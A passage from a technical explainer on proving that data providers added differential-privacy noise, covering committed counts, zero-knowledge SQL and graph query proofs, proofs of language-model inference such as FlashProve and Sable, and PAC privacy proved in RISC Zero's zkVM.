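| 0.5 | 391 | 9.9 | 4,883 |
| 0.1 | 9,765 | 49.4 | 122,061 |

The smaller number, 392 coins, is enough at these settings. For ε = 0.5, δ calculated directly from the binomial distribution is below 10⁻⁶. The larger number makes the noise about 3.5 times as wide for no benefit.

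The smaller formula holds only for small ε. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives a single coin. A true count of 130 would then become 130 or 131 before the subtraction, and 129 would become 129 or 130, so half the time the answer would reveal that the woman is in the data. Bell and colleagues state the restriction, but they also report a running time of 5 milliseconds at ε = 10, where their formula gives fewer than ten coins, too few to achieve the tiny δ they set.

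### Splitting the records among servers

In Biswas and Cormode's multi-server version, each person splits their own 0 or 1 into random-looking shares, so no single company sees the records. With two servers and numbers that wrap around to 0 at 1,439, someone with a 1 might send 900 to one server and 540 to the other, since 900 + 540 = 1,440, which wraps around to 1.

The person also publishes a commitment to each share. Anyone can multiply the two commitments to get a commitment to the original value, and the person proves that this value is 0 or 1. Each server then adds up its shares, adds noise and proves its total as above. The two published totals sum to the noisy count.

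Each server has to add the full amount of noise, because a server that colludes with the verifier can subtract its own noise from the answer. Two servers therefore flip 784 coins in total, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 14 instead of 9.9.

The same method produces histograms, such as the number of people in each of ten income bands. Each person submits a 1 for their own band and a 0 for the others. Removing one person changes only one of the ten counts, so every count can use the full ε. The servers do ten times the work they would for a single count.

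Mozilla has deployed two similar systems, Prio and Poplar, which check people's submissions with much less computation. Biswas and Cormode point out that in Poplar a single corrupt server can discard an honest person's record, or help an accomplice submit an invalid value, without the honest server noticing. Their public proofs prevent both attacks, but checking submissions takes about ten times as long.

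### Questions the provider didn't expect

A commitment to whether each person earns $50,000 or more can be used only for that question. Bell and colleagues instead have the provider commit to every binary digit of every record, so that analysts can choose their questions later. To count the people for whom digit a or digit b is 1, the verifier adds the totals for a and b and subtracts the number of people for whom both are 1. The verifier can't compute that last number from the commitments to the digits, because Pedersen commitments can be added but not multiplied. The provider therefore commits in advance to a total for every combination of digits that a question might need.

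They tested this on a US Census sample of 7,000 people, with 37 digits per person for age, sex, income and education. All the combinations of 37 digits would number about 137 billion, so they allowed at most six digits per combination, which still left more than 2.3 million. The work divides into two stages:

- Offline, before any question, the provider needed 136 seconds to commit to the totals. The coin tosses for one question at ε = 1 took about half a second.
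- Online, the question was how many people reported an income above $262,144. It required 63 of the committed totals. Answering took 1.9 milliseconds, of which 1.6 went into combining commitments, and checking the result took 38 microseconds.

If a public registrar combines the commitments, the user does only the 38-microsecond check. The online time doesn't depend on the number of people or on ε, because the offline stage does all the work that depends on them.

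The 136-second figure applies only if the provider commits honestly. If the provider might cheat, it must also prove that the committed value for each person and each combination is valid, which takes about 16 billion small proofs. In a smaller test, 131,072 such proofs took about 38 seconds on one core. At that rate the census sample would take nearly two months, although many machines could share the work.

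The limit of six digits also excludes ordinary questions, such as whether someone earns $50,000 or more, which depends on combinations of up to 19 binary digits of income. The $262,144 threshold needs only the top few digits because it equals 2¹⁸. The provider could store the answer to the $50,000 question as an extra digit, but only if it knew the question before committing.

For a plain count over a million records, with ε = 0.095 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Bell and colleagues compared their system with the earlier one:

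| Step | Biswas and Cormode | Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks that every record is 0 or 1 | 169 s | 156 s |
| Provider commits to its coins and proves them | 53 s | 4.0 s |
| Verifier checks the coins | 45 s | 5.0 s |
| Public coin tosses | 33 s | 0.15 s |
| Provider adds everything up | 79 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Verifier checks the answer | 189 ms | 0.037 ms |

The figures for the older protocol come from timing its operations separately, and the two teams used different computers. Most of the saving on coins comes from the choice of formula, since Biswas and Cormode's formula uses 262,144 coins and Bell and colleagues' uses about 21,000. In the last row, the older protocol's figure includes multiplying all the commitments together, which Bell and colleagues do in advance.

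The system handles only counts of people who meet a condition. The provider could also use the commitments to open the total income of all 7,000 people, by counting the people with a 1 in each binary digit of their income and adding up those counts, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on. But one person can change the total by millions of dollars, so noise with a standard deviation of 9.9 would not hide anyone's income. Someone therefore has to check that each query is a yes-or-no condition before the provider answers it.

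### Letting the query language bound the sensitivity

VerDP, the first system to prove differentially private answers, automated this check. Narayan, Feldman and colleagues (2015) built it for medical and social research, where a curator such as a census bureau collects the data and an outside analyst studies it. They worried that an analyst who found 47 cancer patients but wanted 150 could publish 150 and claim the noise was +103.

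The analyst writes each query in a language called VFuzz, whose compiler tracks the sensitivity of each result, meaning the most that one record can change it. A count of the rows that pass a filter has a sensitivity of 1. If the query then multiplies the count by 3, the compiler records a sensitivity of 3, and at ε = 0.5 the Laplace noise gets a scale of 6 instead of 2. A query can release a number only through an instruction that adds this noise. The compiler checks all this without looking at the data, so readers can repeat the check.

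The language also stops the circuit's size from leaking information about the data. Suppose a query sorts patients into clusters and repeats a step until the clusters stop changing. If the circuit had exactly as many repetitions as the real data needs, anyone who saw its size could work out that number. VFuzz therefore forbids loops whose number of repetitions depends on private data. It also pads every filtered table to its original length with blank rows that the count ignores.

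A VerDP proof has three parts:

1. The analyst splits the table into blocks of 2,048 rows. For each block it proves that the rows belong to the database the curator committed to, and that it filtered and counted them correctly. It publishes only a commitment to each block's count.
2. It proves that it added the hidden block counts correctly, two at a time.
3. It proves that it computed the noise from a seed that the curator had chosen and committed to, and added it to the total.

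The circuit computes the noise with the textbook logarithm formula, approximated by 16 rounds of Newton's method. The seed has only 32 bits, so with a random sign the noise can take at most about 8.6 billion values. If the answers kept 32 binary digits after the point, the noise would skip about 98% of the possible values in its range, and answers could leak in the same way as with floating-point noise. Rounding the answers to whole numbers inside the proof would avoid this.

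A histogram query over 63,488 rows took 32 rented machines just under two hours and cost $128. Counting the people over 40 cost $64. The proof was 20 kilobytes and took about one second to check.

VerDP trusts the curator, who picks the seed and generates the keys for the proofs. A cloud company that both holds the data and answers the queries would do these jobs itself, and could try seeds until it found a convenient one. The compiler also can't tell whether a query does what its author claims, so a dishonest analyst could write one that misleads readers who don't study the code.

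### Proving SQL queries

Most companies query their databases in SQL, which can also sort, group and combine tables. In *PoneglyphDB*, Gu, Fang and Nawab (2024) turn SQL queries into circuits and prove the answers against a committed database. They describe it as the first system to do this for arbitrary SQL with proofs that reveal nothing beyond the answer and need no messages from the verifier. ZKSQL, an earlier system, keeps its circuits smaller by exchanging messages with the verifier, but its proofs convince only the verifier who took part.

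Other researchers have applied the same idea to graph databases, which store links between records. *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025) gives the example of a data owner who proves that a path connects two nodes without revealing the rest of the graph. The *VerfGraph* system (2026) ties the public result to a short commitment to the whole graph.

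### How the verifier knows that no rows are missing

In an SQL proof, the circuit has to account for every row of the committed table, because the rows have no separate commitments that the verifier could multiply together.

For a filter, the provider gives each row a flag, which is 1 if the income x is below the threshold t and 0 otherwise. The circuit checks that

0 ≤ (x − t) + flag · u < u,

where u is a number larger than any income. With t = 50,000 and u = 10 million, an income of 40,000 gives −10,000 with flag 0 and 9,990,000 with flag 1, so only flag 1 passes. An income of 62,000 gives 12,000 with flag 0 and 10,012,000 with flag 1, so only flag 0 passes. The provider therefore has no choice about any row, provided that a separate equation forces each flag to be 0 or 1. Without that equation, it could pick some other field element that lands in the range and distort the count. By the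 cost estimates of Gu and colleagues, this check takes about ten constraints per row when incomes have 64 bits.

Grouping and finding a maximum require a sorted table, and the provider could drop or duplicate rows while sorting. To check for this, the circuit adds a random number α to every entry in each table, multiplies the results, and compares the two products. If a column is 3, 1, 2 and α is 10, the original gives 13 · 11 · 12 = 1,716, and so does the sorted version 1, 2, 3. Replacing the 3 with a second 2 would give 11 · 12 · 12 = 1,584. The hash that supplies α depends on both columns, so the provider can't choose a fake column to fit a known α. For 1,000 rows, a wrong column passes for at most 1,000 values of α out of about 2²⁵⁴.

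A provider can also hide rows in a join, which combines two tables. Suppose one table lists patients and another lists hospital visits. The provider could leave out patient 5 by falsely claiming that patient 5 has no visits. To rule this out, the provider has to divide each table into matched and unmatched rows and prove, with the same product test, that the two parts together make up the original table. It then takes the unmatched patient numbers and the patient numbers in the visits table, removes repeats within each list, merges the lists in order, and proves that the merged list strictly increases. For example, an unmatched patient 6 and visits by patients 4, 5 and 7 give 4, 5, 6, 7, which passes. If the provider also listed patient 5 as unmatched, the number 5 would appear twice and the proof would fail.

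Gu and colleagues add dummy rows so that the size of the circuit doesn't reveal how many rows matched. To catch rows that the provider left out before committing, they rely on an outside auditor who reads the raw data and confirms that the commitment matches it.

### What a noisy SQL proof would need

PoneglyphDB doesn't prove that noise was added. Gu and colleagues leave differential privacy to future work and expect it to make the circuits larger. VerfGraph likewise guarantees an exact answer, by proving that the result follows from the query and the committed graph.

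The circuit would have to keep the exact answer hidden, add the noise and output only the sum. The noise could come from a circuit like the one Sun and He designed for Laplace noise. Its random bits would again need a source outside the provider, such as a beacon.

Joins also make the sensitivity harder to bound. If a query counts hospital visits and one patient has 40 of them, removing that patient changes the answer by 40, and Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 needs a scale of 80 instead of 2. The circuit would have to cap the number of visits it counts per patient and prove that it applied the cap. Bell and colleagues list several SQL engines that add differential privacy, including ones from Google and Uber and one that the US Census Bureau uses, but all of them rely on the operator being honest.

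## How can a provider prove what a hidden model computed?

The provider might also sell answers from a model it trained on the patients' records. It could train two models, one with privacy noise and a more accurate one without, then show the noisy model to an auditor and answer paying customers with the other. A proof of inference rules this out. The provider publishes a commitment to one model's weights, the numbers set during training, and then proves for each answer that the committed weights produced it.

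Most work on these proofs addresses a different fraud. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues worry that companies will save money by secretly answering with a smaller model. The same proof catches a provider that answers with any model other than the one it committed to. Showing that the provider added noise in training requires a separate proof about the same commitment.

### Turning a model into whole numbers

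A neural network works in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, called an activation function, to each result. Language models also have attention steps, which calculate how much earlier tokens (words or parts of words) affect each token.

Servers run models with floating-point numbers, and results for the same question can differ slightly depending on the software and on which other requests the server handles at the same time. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, that one changed token then changes every later one. A proof needs an exact result, so designers replace the model with a whole-number version, and the provider has to answer users with that version too.

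Take a tiny layer with the weights 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 1, and inputs for two tokens. Multiplying every weight and input by 4 puts them in fixed-point form, which the noise circuits also use:

| | Weights W | Inputs X (one column per token) | Product Y = W · X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 16, 20 |
| Second row | 1, 4 | 2, 6 | 13, 25 |

The first entry of Y is 2 · 5 + 3 · 2 = 16. As with any fixed-point product, the layer must then scale Y back down, here by dividing by 4 and rounding.

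Rounding changes the model a little. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, has the same top-ranked next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test on Wikipedia text. The effect on practical tasks can be smaller. For two newer Qwen models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. Rounding doesn't weaken a differential privacy guarantee from training, because anything computed from the noisy weights alone keeps the same protection.

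### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in a model. Repeating them inside a circuit would take a great deal of computation, but a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s makes this unnecessary.

After the provider has committed to W, X and Y, the verifier picks a random vector r, say (7, 10), with each number between 0 and 100. Both sides of the equation W · X = Y should give the same result when multiplied by r:

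1. X · r = (5 · 7 + 1 · 10, 2 · 7 + 6 · 10) = (45, 74).
2. W · (45, 74) = (2 · 45 + 3 · 74, 1 · 45 + 4 · 74) = (312, 341).
3. Y · r = (16 · 7 + 20 · 10, 13 · 7 + 25 · 10) = (312, 341).

If the provider had claimed 21 instead of 20, step 3 would give 322 instead of 312. A provider that knew r in advance could fool the check by claiming 26 and 13 for the first row, since 26 · 7 + 13 · 10 is also 312. If r is chosen after the provider makes its claim, a wrong row passes for at most one in 101 choices of r. Real systems choose from so many numbers that the chance is negligible.

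The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times instead of multiplying two matrices. For matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this takes 3 million multiplications, while the ordinary method takes a billion. The provider still computes the product once, which it has to do anyway to answer the question.

The verifier can't do these steps itself when W is secret, so modern systems use a second random vector, such as s = (3, 5), to further reduce each side of the claim to a single number. The right side becomes 3 · 312 + 5 · 341 = 2,641. For the left side, the verifier needs s · W = (11, 29) multiplied by (45, 74), which is 11 · 45 + 29 · 74, also 2,641.

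A method called the sumcheck protocol then removes the sum:

1. The provider draws a straight line through each pair, so that 11 and 29 become 11 + 18t, and 45 and 74 become 45 + 29t. At t = 0 and t = 1 the lines return the original numbers.
2. It sends the product of the two lines, 495 + 1,129t + 522t².
3. The verifier checks that the values at t = 0 and t = 1, which are 495 and 2,146, add up to 2,641.
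4. It picks a random t, say 4, where the formula gives 13,363. The provider now has to show only that the lines give 83 and 161 there, since 83 · 161 = 13,363.

Each round halves the length of the sum, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The final value, 83, is the sum of the four weights, each multiplied by a publicly known number: −9 · 2 + 12 · 3 − 15 · 1 + 20 · 4. The provider proves that the committed weights give this value.

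The 83 leaks information about the weights. Four proofs with different random multipliers would give four equations, enough to solve for all four weights. A zero-knowledge version has to mask such numbers, and Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that a company using proofs like Sable's for a closed model would reveal its weights after about 20,000 proofs. As built, the system suits open models, or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights.

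### Rounding and activations

A provider could cheat when rounding if the circuit doesn't limit the values it accepts. Dividing 13 by 4 gives 3 with a remainder of 1, so the circuit checks that 13 = 4 · 3 + 1. In arithmetic that wraps around at 101, the equation 13 = 4 · 28 + 2 also holds, because 114 wraps around to 13. The provider could therefore pass off 28 as the rounded result. To prevent this, the circuit must limit the remainder to 0 to 3 and the result to at most 24, so that the right-hand side can never reach 101.

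The same problem arises in real systems, which use a larger prime. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 540 million. Solberg sets bounds for every equation and proves that none can wrap around.

Lookup tables enforce these limits. In the example the four remainders are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the table lists 0, 1, 2 and 3. The provider commits to how often it used each row, here 2, 2, 0 and 0 times. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and the two sides must agree:

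1/10 + 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/10 + 2/11 + 0/12 + 0/13.

A forbidden remainder of 7 would add 1/17 on the left, and no row of the table could match it. The method fails if the provider makes too many lookups at once. With a prime of 101, using the forbidden 7 exactly 101 times would add 101/17, which wraps around to 0. Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, so it splits them into groups of about a billion, keeping the number of lookups in each group below the prime it uses.

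The provider can prove activation functions the same way, using a table that lists every allowed input beside its output. The proof shows that each pair the provider used is a row of the table. These steps now take longer to prove than the matrix products. One example is softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into proportions. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving training, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Proving the products with weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds in total per model.

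### One commitment for every user

Each proof refers to the provider's published commitment to its model's weights, so two users who check their proofs against the same commitment know that the same weights produced both answers. The commitment has to be public, because a provider that sent each customer a different one could still give each a different model.

For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. For a secret model, users can check only that the model stays the same, not what it contains. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside cryptographers and released in November 2026, takes this approach. The provider needs about 39 minutes to make a 6.5 MB commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. After that,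 the provider needs a new commitment, and users need evidence that it was made from the same model.

Even with fixed weights, language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so a provider that controls this randomness could retry until it got a convenient reply, just as it could with noise. In Sable, the random choices come from a seed that depends on a number the user supplies, and the proof covers every token and the rule for when to stop. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply the provider cuts short still passes as a shorter reply.

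### Proving an ordinary program

Sable and FlashProve use circuits designed for particular kinds of model. A zkVM instead uses one fixed circuit that describes a processor, so it can prove the run of any program compiled for that processor without a new circuit. RISC Zero's zkVM runs programs compiled for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Developers usually write these programs in Rust.

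RISC Zero splits the work between two programs, the guest and the host. The guest is the program that the proof covers. The host starts the guest, feeds it inputs and produces the proof. Both run on the provider's machines, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the host. For the hospital model, a run could go like this:

1. The host passes the secret weights and the user's question to the guest.
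2. The guest hashes the weights, runs the model, and writes the hash, the question and the answer to a public record called the journal.
3. The host produces a receipt, which contains the journal and a proof that the guest's code wrote it.
4. The verifier checks the receipt against the image ID, a hash that identifies the guest's compiled code. It also compares the hash of the weights in the journal with the one the provider published.

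If the host supplies different weights, the hash in the journal won't match. If the programmer forgot to write the hash to the journal, a valid receipt would show only that some set of weights gives this answer, which is true of almost any answer.

Like the hash in a secure chip's attestation, the image ID identifies a program, including any bugs it has. The receipt also proves that the program produced the reported output, without requiring trust in a chip maker, although flaws in the zkVM can undermine that proof. Repetto and colleagues built their PAC-privacy system on RISC Zero.

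This convenience makes proving slower. For every instruction, the circuit has to check that the processor fetched the right one, read the right values and stored the result correctly, and that each value loaded from memory is the last one stored there. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, plus the loads and additions around them. RISC Zero's processor also has no floating-point instructions, so each floating-point operation takes many integer instructions.

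A guest can use the random-vector check too. The host computes the product outside the proof and passes it to the guest, which hashes all three matrices to get r and runs the check. This removes most of the arithmetic from the proof, but the programmer has to think about proofs again, which the zkVM was meant to make unnecessary.

### What proofs for language models cost

For several years these proofs were too slow for anything but small models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, and repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. For the 7-billion-weight version, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds of proving per inference, with a 183 kB proof that took 2.4 seconds to check.

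The 18-day estimate assumes a separate proof for each new token. That isn't necessary, because a language model can process a finished text in one pass and recompute its prediction at every position. The provider can write the whole reply first and prove one pass over it, as Sable does. The newest systems are also much faster for each token:

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
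| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 16 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights |
| Proving time | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 450 s |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Checking time | 17 s on 24 processor threads, 21 s on one | 19 s on one processor core | 10 milliseconds |
| Hardware for proving | One Nvidia H100 GPU | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU | One Nvidia RTX 6000D GPU |
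| Hides the weights | Yes | No | By design, but the argument for the tested version is incomplete |

The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve averages 9 seconds per request, but it proves 24 requests together, so a single user waits nearly four minutes. By default, it checks only the one token that follows the 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test than whether the model ranked that token first.

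Proving a reply still takes far more computation than generating it. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server running the same model. A company that proved every reply would need at least 72 more GPUs for each one that serves customers. Solberg puts the cost of Sable at 41 to 50 times that of running its own whole-number model, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a standard server and Sable's is its own software.

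Proving the computation takes more time per token for long texts, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable takes 253 seconds for four separate texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens.

Ordinary processors can also handle proofs for small models. Solberg writes that Qu and colleagues' system takes about 22 seconds on a CPU to prove a GPT-2 computation, GPT-2 being a small language model from 2019. Proving time depends heavily on the software, though. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), another system needed 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 for the large one, with texts of only 16 tokens.

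*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets the provider keep its normal floating-point model and checks only a random sample of the computation, allowing for rounding errors. With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the proving time. Song chose the defaults to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, and they may be enough for that. But adding privacy noise takes a tiny share of the computation, so a provider could skip it and stay far below either limit. A proof that the noise was added therefore has to check that step every time.

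Companies have only started to offer such proofs. Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". Attestable launched proofs of inference in August 2026, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that by 12 August the firm had not named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders repeat its benchmarks. In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor or control how companies run AI models, using evidence from four vendors. Fifteen already rest on commercial technology, but Ansari concludes that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, which a patient who suspects the provider can't assume.

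### A cheaper check for public models

Some verification can add very little work if the user is already hiding the question from the provider. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods in which two servers run a model together without either seeing the input. The user hides three extra tokens at random places in the question and arranges the attention step so that they don't affect the answer. A trusted party has already computed the real model's outputs for those tokens, so the user can compare them with what the servers return.

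The comparison can detect small changes to a model. On the measure that Pal and colleagues use, honest reruns of the same model differed by at most 10.9, while one extra training step changed the outputs by at least 471. But the check usually misses a provider that saves work by dropping one token at random. With a 128-token question, the dropped token is an ordinary one 98% of the time, and then the check passes.

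An improved version mixes one of 100 secret noise patterns into every token of the question, and a small trained program identifies the pattern from the output. This noise is a test signal and does not protect anyone's record. On Llama-2-7B, generating 100 tokens took 38 minutes, compared with 10 hours for zkLLM. The program is right about 99% of the time, and the user accepts an answer only if the program is right at every token. If its errors are independent, the user would reject about 72% of honest answers to a 128-token question.

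Newer proofs have also removed much of the speed advantage. The improved version handled a 131-token input in 22 seconds, or about 6 tokens a second, while FlashProve handles 110 tokens a second on a larger model and better hardware. Pal and colleagues assume public weights, which is the main obstacle for a hidden medical model. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also covers only open models. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes about 12 milliseconds to check, but each proof contains some of the model's weights.

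### What the proof still reveals

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, but the verifier has to know which computation it is checking. The circuit is usually public, which reveals the number and width of the model's layers. The size of a proof can also reveal layer width. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that proofs from EZKL, an older tool, grew to more than 14 MB as the layers got wider, while NanoZK's stayed between 3.2 and 3.7 kB each. But NanoZK proves each layer separately, so a verifier can count the layers unless the provider adds dummy proofs.

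Song tries to hide the depth, width and number format as well, by publishing only upper limits on the model's size. Users can still see how many tokens the model used, including hidden reasoning tokens, and when the provider changes its commitment. Song also shows that if rounding errors in the hidden computation sometimes grow too large for an honest provider to produce a proof, each failure reveals something about that computation, and users can get a reliable signal by asking enough questions.

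The answers themselves can reveal far more. If the tiny layer above were a whole model, a user could send the input (1, 0) and get back (2, 1), the first column of the secret weights, then send (0, 1) to get the second. The weights of real language models are harder to extract, but the models can repeat passages from their training data. If one repeats a patient's record, the proof of inference is still valid, and it shows that the text came from the model.

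## Can a proof show that enough noise was added?

A provider that sells answers from a hidden model can add noise to the answers themselves, so that each reveals less about the patients in the training data. It can prove the size of the noise using the model commitment, jointly tossed seed and sampling circuit already described. The verifier also has to know whether noise of that size is enough to protect the patients.

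Sensitivity, the most that one record can change an answer, is easy to bound for a count, because one record changes it by at most 1. Nobody has a comparable limit for a typical neural network. Removing one patient's X-ray from the training data changes the weights, and therefore the answers, in ways that are hard to predict. Xiao and Devadas (2023), in *PAC Privacy*, point out that computing the sensitivity of an arbitrary program is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

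The provider could add enough noise to cover the largest change that removing one patient could cause. Suppose a model reports probabilities for "pneumonia" and "healthy". In principle, retraining it without one patient could change its output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a total change of 2. At ε = 0.5, that requires adding Laplace noise of scale 4 to each probability, which makes the answer useless because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

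### Letting many models vote

A differential privacy method called PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) adds noise to the votes of many models. Suppose the provider splits 50,000 X-rays, one per patient, into 250 groups of 200 and trains a separate model on each group. For a new X-ray, 180 models vote "pneumonia" and 70 vote "healthy". Removing one patient can change at most one vote, so the result might become 179 to 71. The two counts then change by 2 in total, so adding Laplace noise of scale 4 to each count gives ε = 0.5. The provider releases only the winner, and with a lead of 110 votes, the noise almost never changes it.

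Each model is weaker, because it learns from 200 X-rays instead of 50,000. Every answer also uses up privacy budget. To answer 1,000 questions within a total ε of 0.5 under basic composition, the provider would need noise of scale 4,000 on counts that never exceed 250. Tighter accounting reduces the noise needed, but when Zhu and colleagues fixed the total budget and raised the number of questions, the voting method's accuracy eventually fell to that of random guessing on all six of their tasks. Researchers therefore mostly use the method to label a limited set of public examples, then train a new model on those labels.

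A provider could prove all 250 votes with proofs of inference, but those proofs wouldn't show that the groups were separate. If it had trained every model on all 50,000 X-rays, one patient could change all 250 votes, and noise of scale 4 would be far too small. The verifier would also need proofs of training.

### The guessing game

PAC privacy avoids sensitivity altogether. Its name, short for "probably approximately correct", comes from learning theory. Xiao and Devadas define it through a game:

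1. The provider draws a secret dataset X at random from a distribution D. For example, it might take a pool of 1,000 patients and toss a coin for each to decide whether to use her record.
2. It runs its program M and publishes M(X).
3. An attacker with unlimited computing power, who knows D and M, makes a guess about X. In the example, the attacker knows all 1,000 records and lacks only the coin tosses.

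The attacker's guess succeeds if it meets a criterion ρ, such as being right about whether a particular woman's record was used. M is (δ, ρ, D)-PAC private if no attacker can succeed with probability 1 − δ or more. Every attacker then fails with probability greater than δ, so a larger δ means stronger privacy, unlike in differential privacy.

Nobody can test every attacker, but one quantity limits them all. The mutual information between X and M(X), written MI, measures how much the output reduces the uncertainty about X on average. If an attacker's chance of success is q before seeing the output and p afterwards, then

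p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ MI(X; M(X)).

The left side is 0 when p = q and grows as p moves away from q. The provider therefore sets a budget B and adds enough noise to keep MI below B. The same budget limits every kind of guess. An attacker trying to pick the right one of 100 equally likely diagnoses starts with a 1% chance of success, and a budget of 1 keeps that chance to at most 36%.

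### From variation to noise

The noise depends on how much the exact output varies from one random dataset to another. For a single number with variance V, Gaussian noise of variance σ² ensures that

MI ≤ ½ · ln(1 + V/σ²) ≤ V/(2σ²).

Setting the right side equal to B gives σ² = V/(2B). An output that never changes needs no noise, because it reveals nothing about which dataset the provider drew.

| Budget B | Noise variance | Highest certainty about one record, starting from 50% | ε that gives the same limit |
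|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | V | 95.2% | 2.98 |
| 1/4 | 2V | 83.8% | 1.64 |
| 1/128 | 64V | 56.2% | 0.25 |
| 1/1,024 | 512V | 52.2% | 0.09 |

When the output has several uncorrelated numbers with variances λ₁ to λ_d, the noise for number i needs the variance

√λᵢ · (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) / (2B).

Suppose the variances are 4 and 1 and the budget is 0.5. The square roots are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, and 2B is 1. The noise variances are 2 · 3 = 6 and 1 · 3 = 3. The bound on the information is then

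½ · ln(1 + 4/6) + ½ · ln(1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.26 + 0.14 = 0.40,

which is within the budget. If the provider gave each number half the budget instead, it would need variances of 8 and 2, or 10 in total instead of 9. For correlated numbers, it first rotates the output into uncorrelated directions and adds the noise there. A matrix called the covariance, Σ, records how much noise goes in each direction.

To find the variances, the provider runs the program on many datasets drawn from D and measures the spread of the outputs. This doesn't require analysing the program itself. Because the measurement is an estimate, Xiao and Devadas add a safety margin that makes the bound hold with a chosen confidence.

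This is convenient, but PAC privacy is a poor choice for simple counts. Suppose 130 women in the pool have the condition. The number of them in a random half of the pool has a variance of 32.5, so a budget of 1/128 requires noise with a standard deviation of 46. Doubling the result to estimate the full count raises the standard deviation to 91. Laplace noise at ε = 0.25 gives the same 56.2% limit with a standard deviation of 5.6. PAC privacy needs more noise because its budget limits what an attacker learns about the whole dataset, while differential privacy limits what the attacker learns about any one person.

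### Proving PAC noise in a zkVM

Under PAC privacy, the size of the noise depends on the data, so the provider has to prove the size as well. Repetto and colleagues do this in RISC Zero's zkVM with the two proofs already described. One covers the calculation of Σ and outputs a hash of Σ, and the other covers the noisy answer.

They tested three programs, and had to rewrite them because the steps in the proof must not depend on the data:

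- K-means sorts points into K clusters and reports the centre of each. The usual version starts from random centres and stops when nothing changes. Theirs starts from the first K points and runs for a fixed number of rounds.
- A support vector machine (SVM) finds a flat boundary between two groups of points. Theirs makes a fixed number of passes over the data.
- The database program answers questions such as the average age of people with more than $11,000. It stores each question as a fixed-length list of lower and upper limits.

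The program also has to remove meaningless variation from the outputs. If K-means finds centres at 10 and 50 but lists them in random order, each position appears to have a variance of 400, although the clusters are always the same. The noise would then be far too large, so the program sorts the centres. For the same reason, it scales every SVM boundary to a standard length and direction.

Repetto and colleagues measured computation in processor cycles, which don't depend on the machine. The K-means test drew 500 points at random from 1,000 for each run, and the number of cycles grew linearly with the number of runs and with K. The SVM test used only 50 points per run, with up to 10 coordinates each. Once Σ is fixed, a noisy K-means result takes about as many cycles as one of the runs used to measure the variation, so measuring it over 128 runs takes about 128 times as many cycles as producing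 the result. They conclude that the method is feasible for small to medium applications, but they don't report proving times in seconds, proof sizes or measurements of accuracy.

The database test has a more basic problem because it measures how the answer varies over random questions, while the guessing game needs the variation over random sets of records. This makes the question the secret in the game, but the user already knows it. The noise may still blur an answer about a small group, but the PAC guarantee does not limit how well someone can guess whether a patient is in the database.

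In the general description, the provider supplies the sample datasets as private input, so it could supply 128 copies of the same dataset. These would show no variation and so require no noise, and the proof would still be valid. In the implementation, the verifier supplies the datasets, which prevents this.

### What the verifier can subtract

Repetto and colleagues assume a verifier that follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can. They write that Σ has to stay private, so one version of their procedure sends the verifier only its hash. But the detailed procedure for computing Σ ends with the provider sending Σ itself. That procedure also lists the exact outputs of the sample runs as public, and anyone can compute Σ from them.

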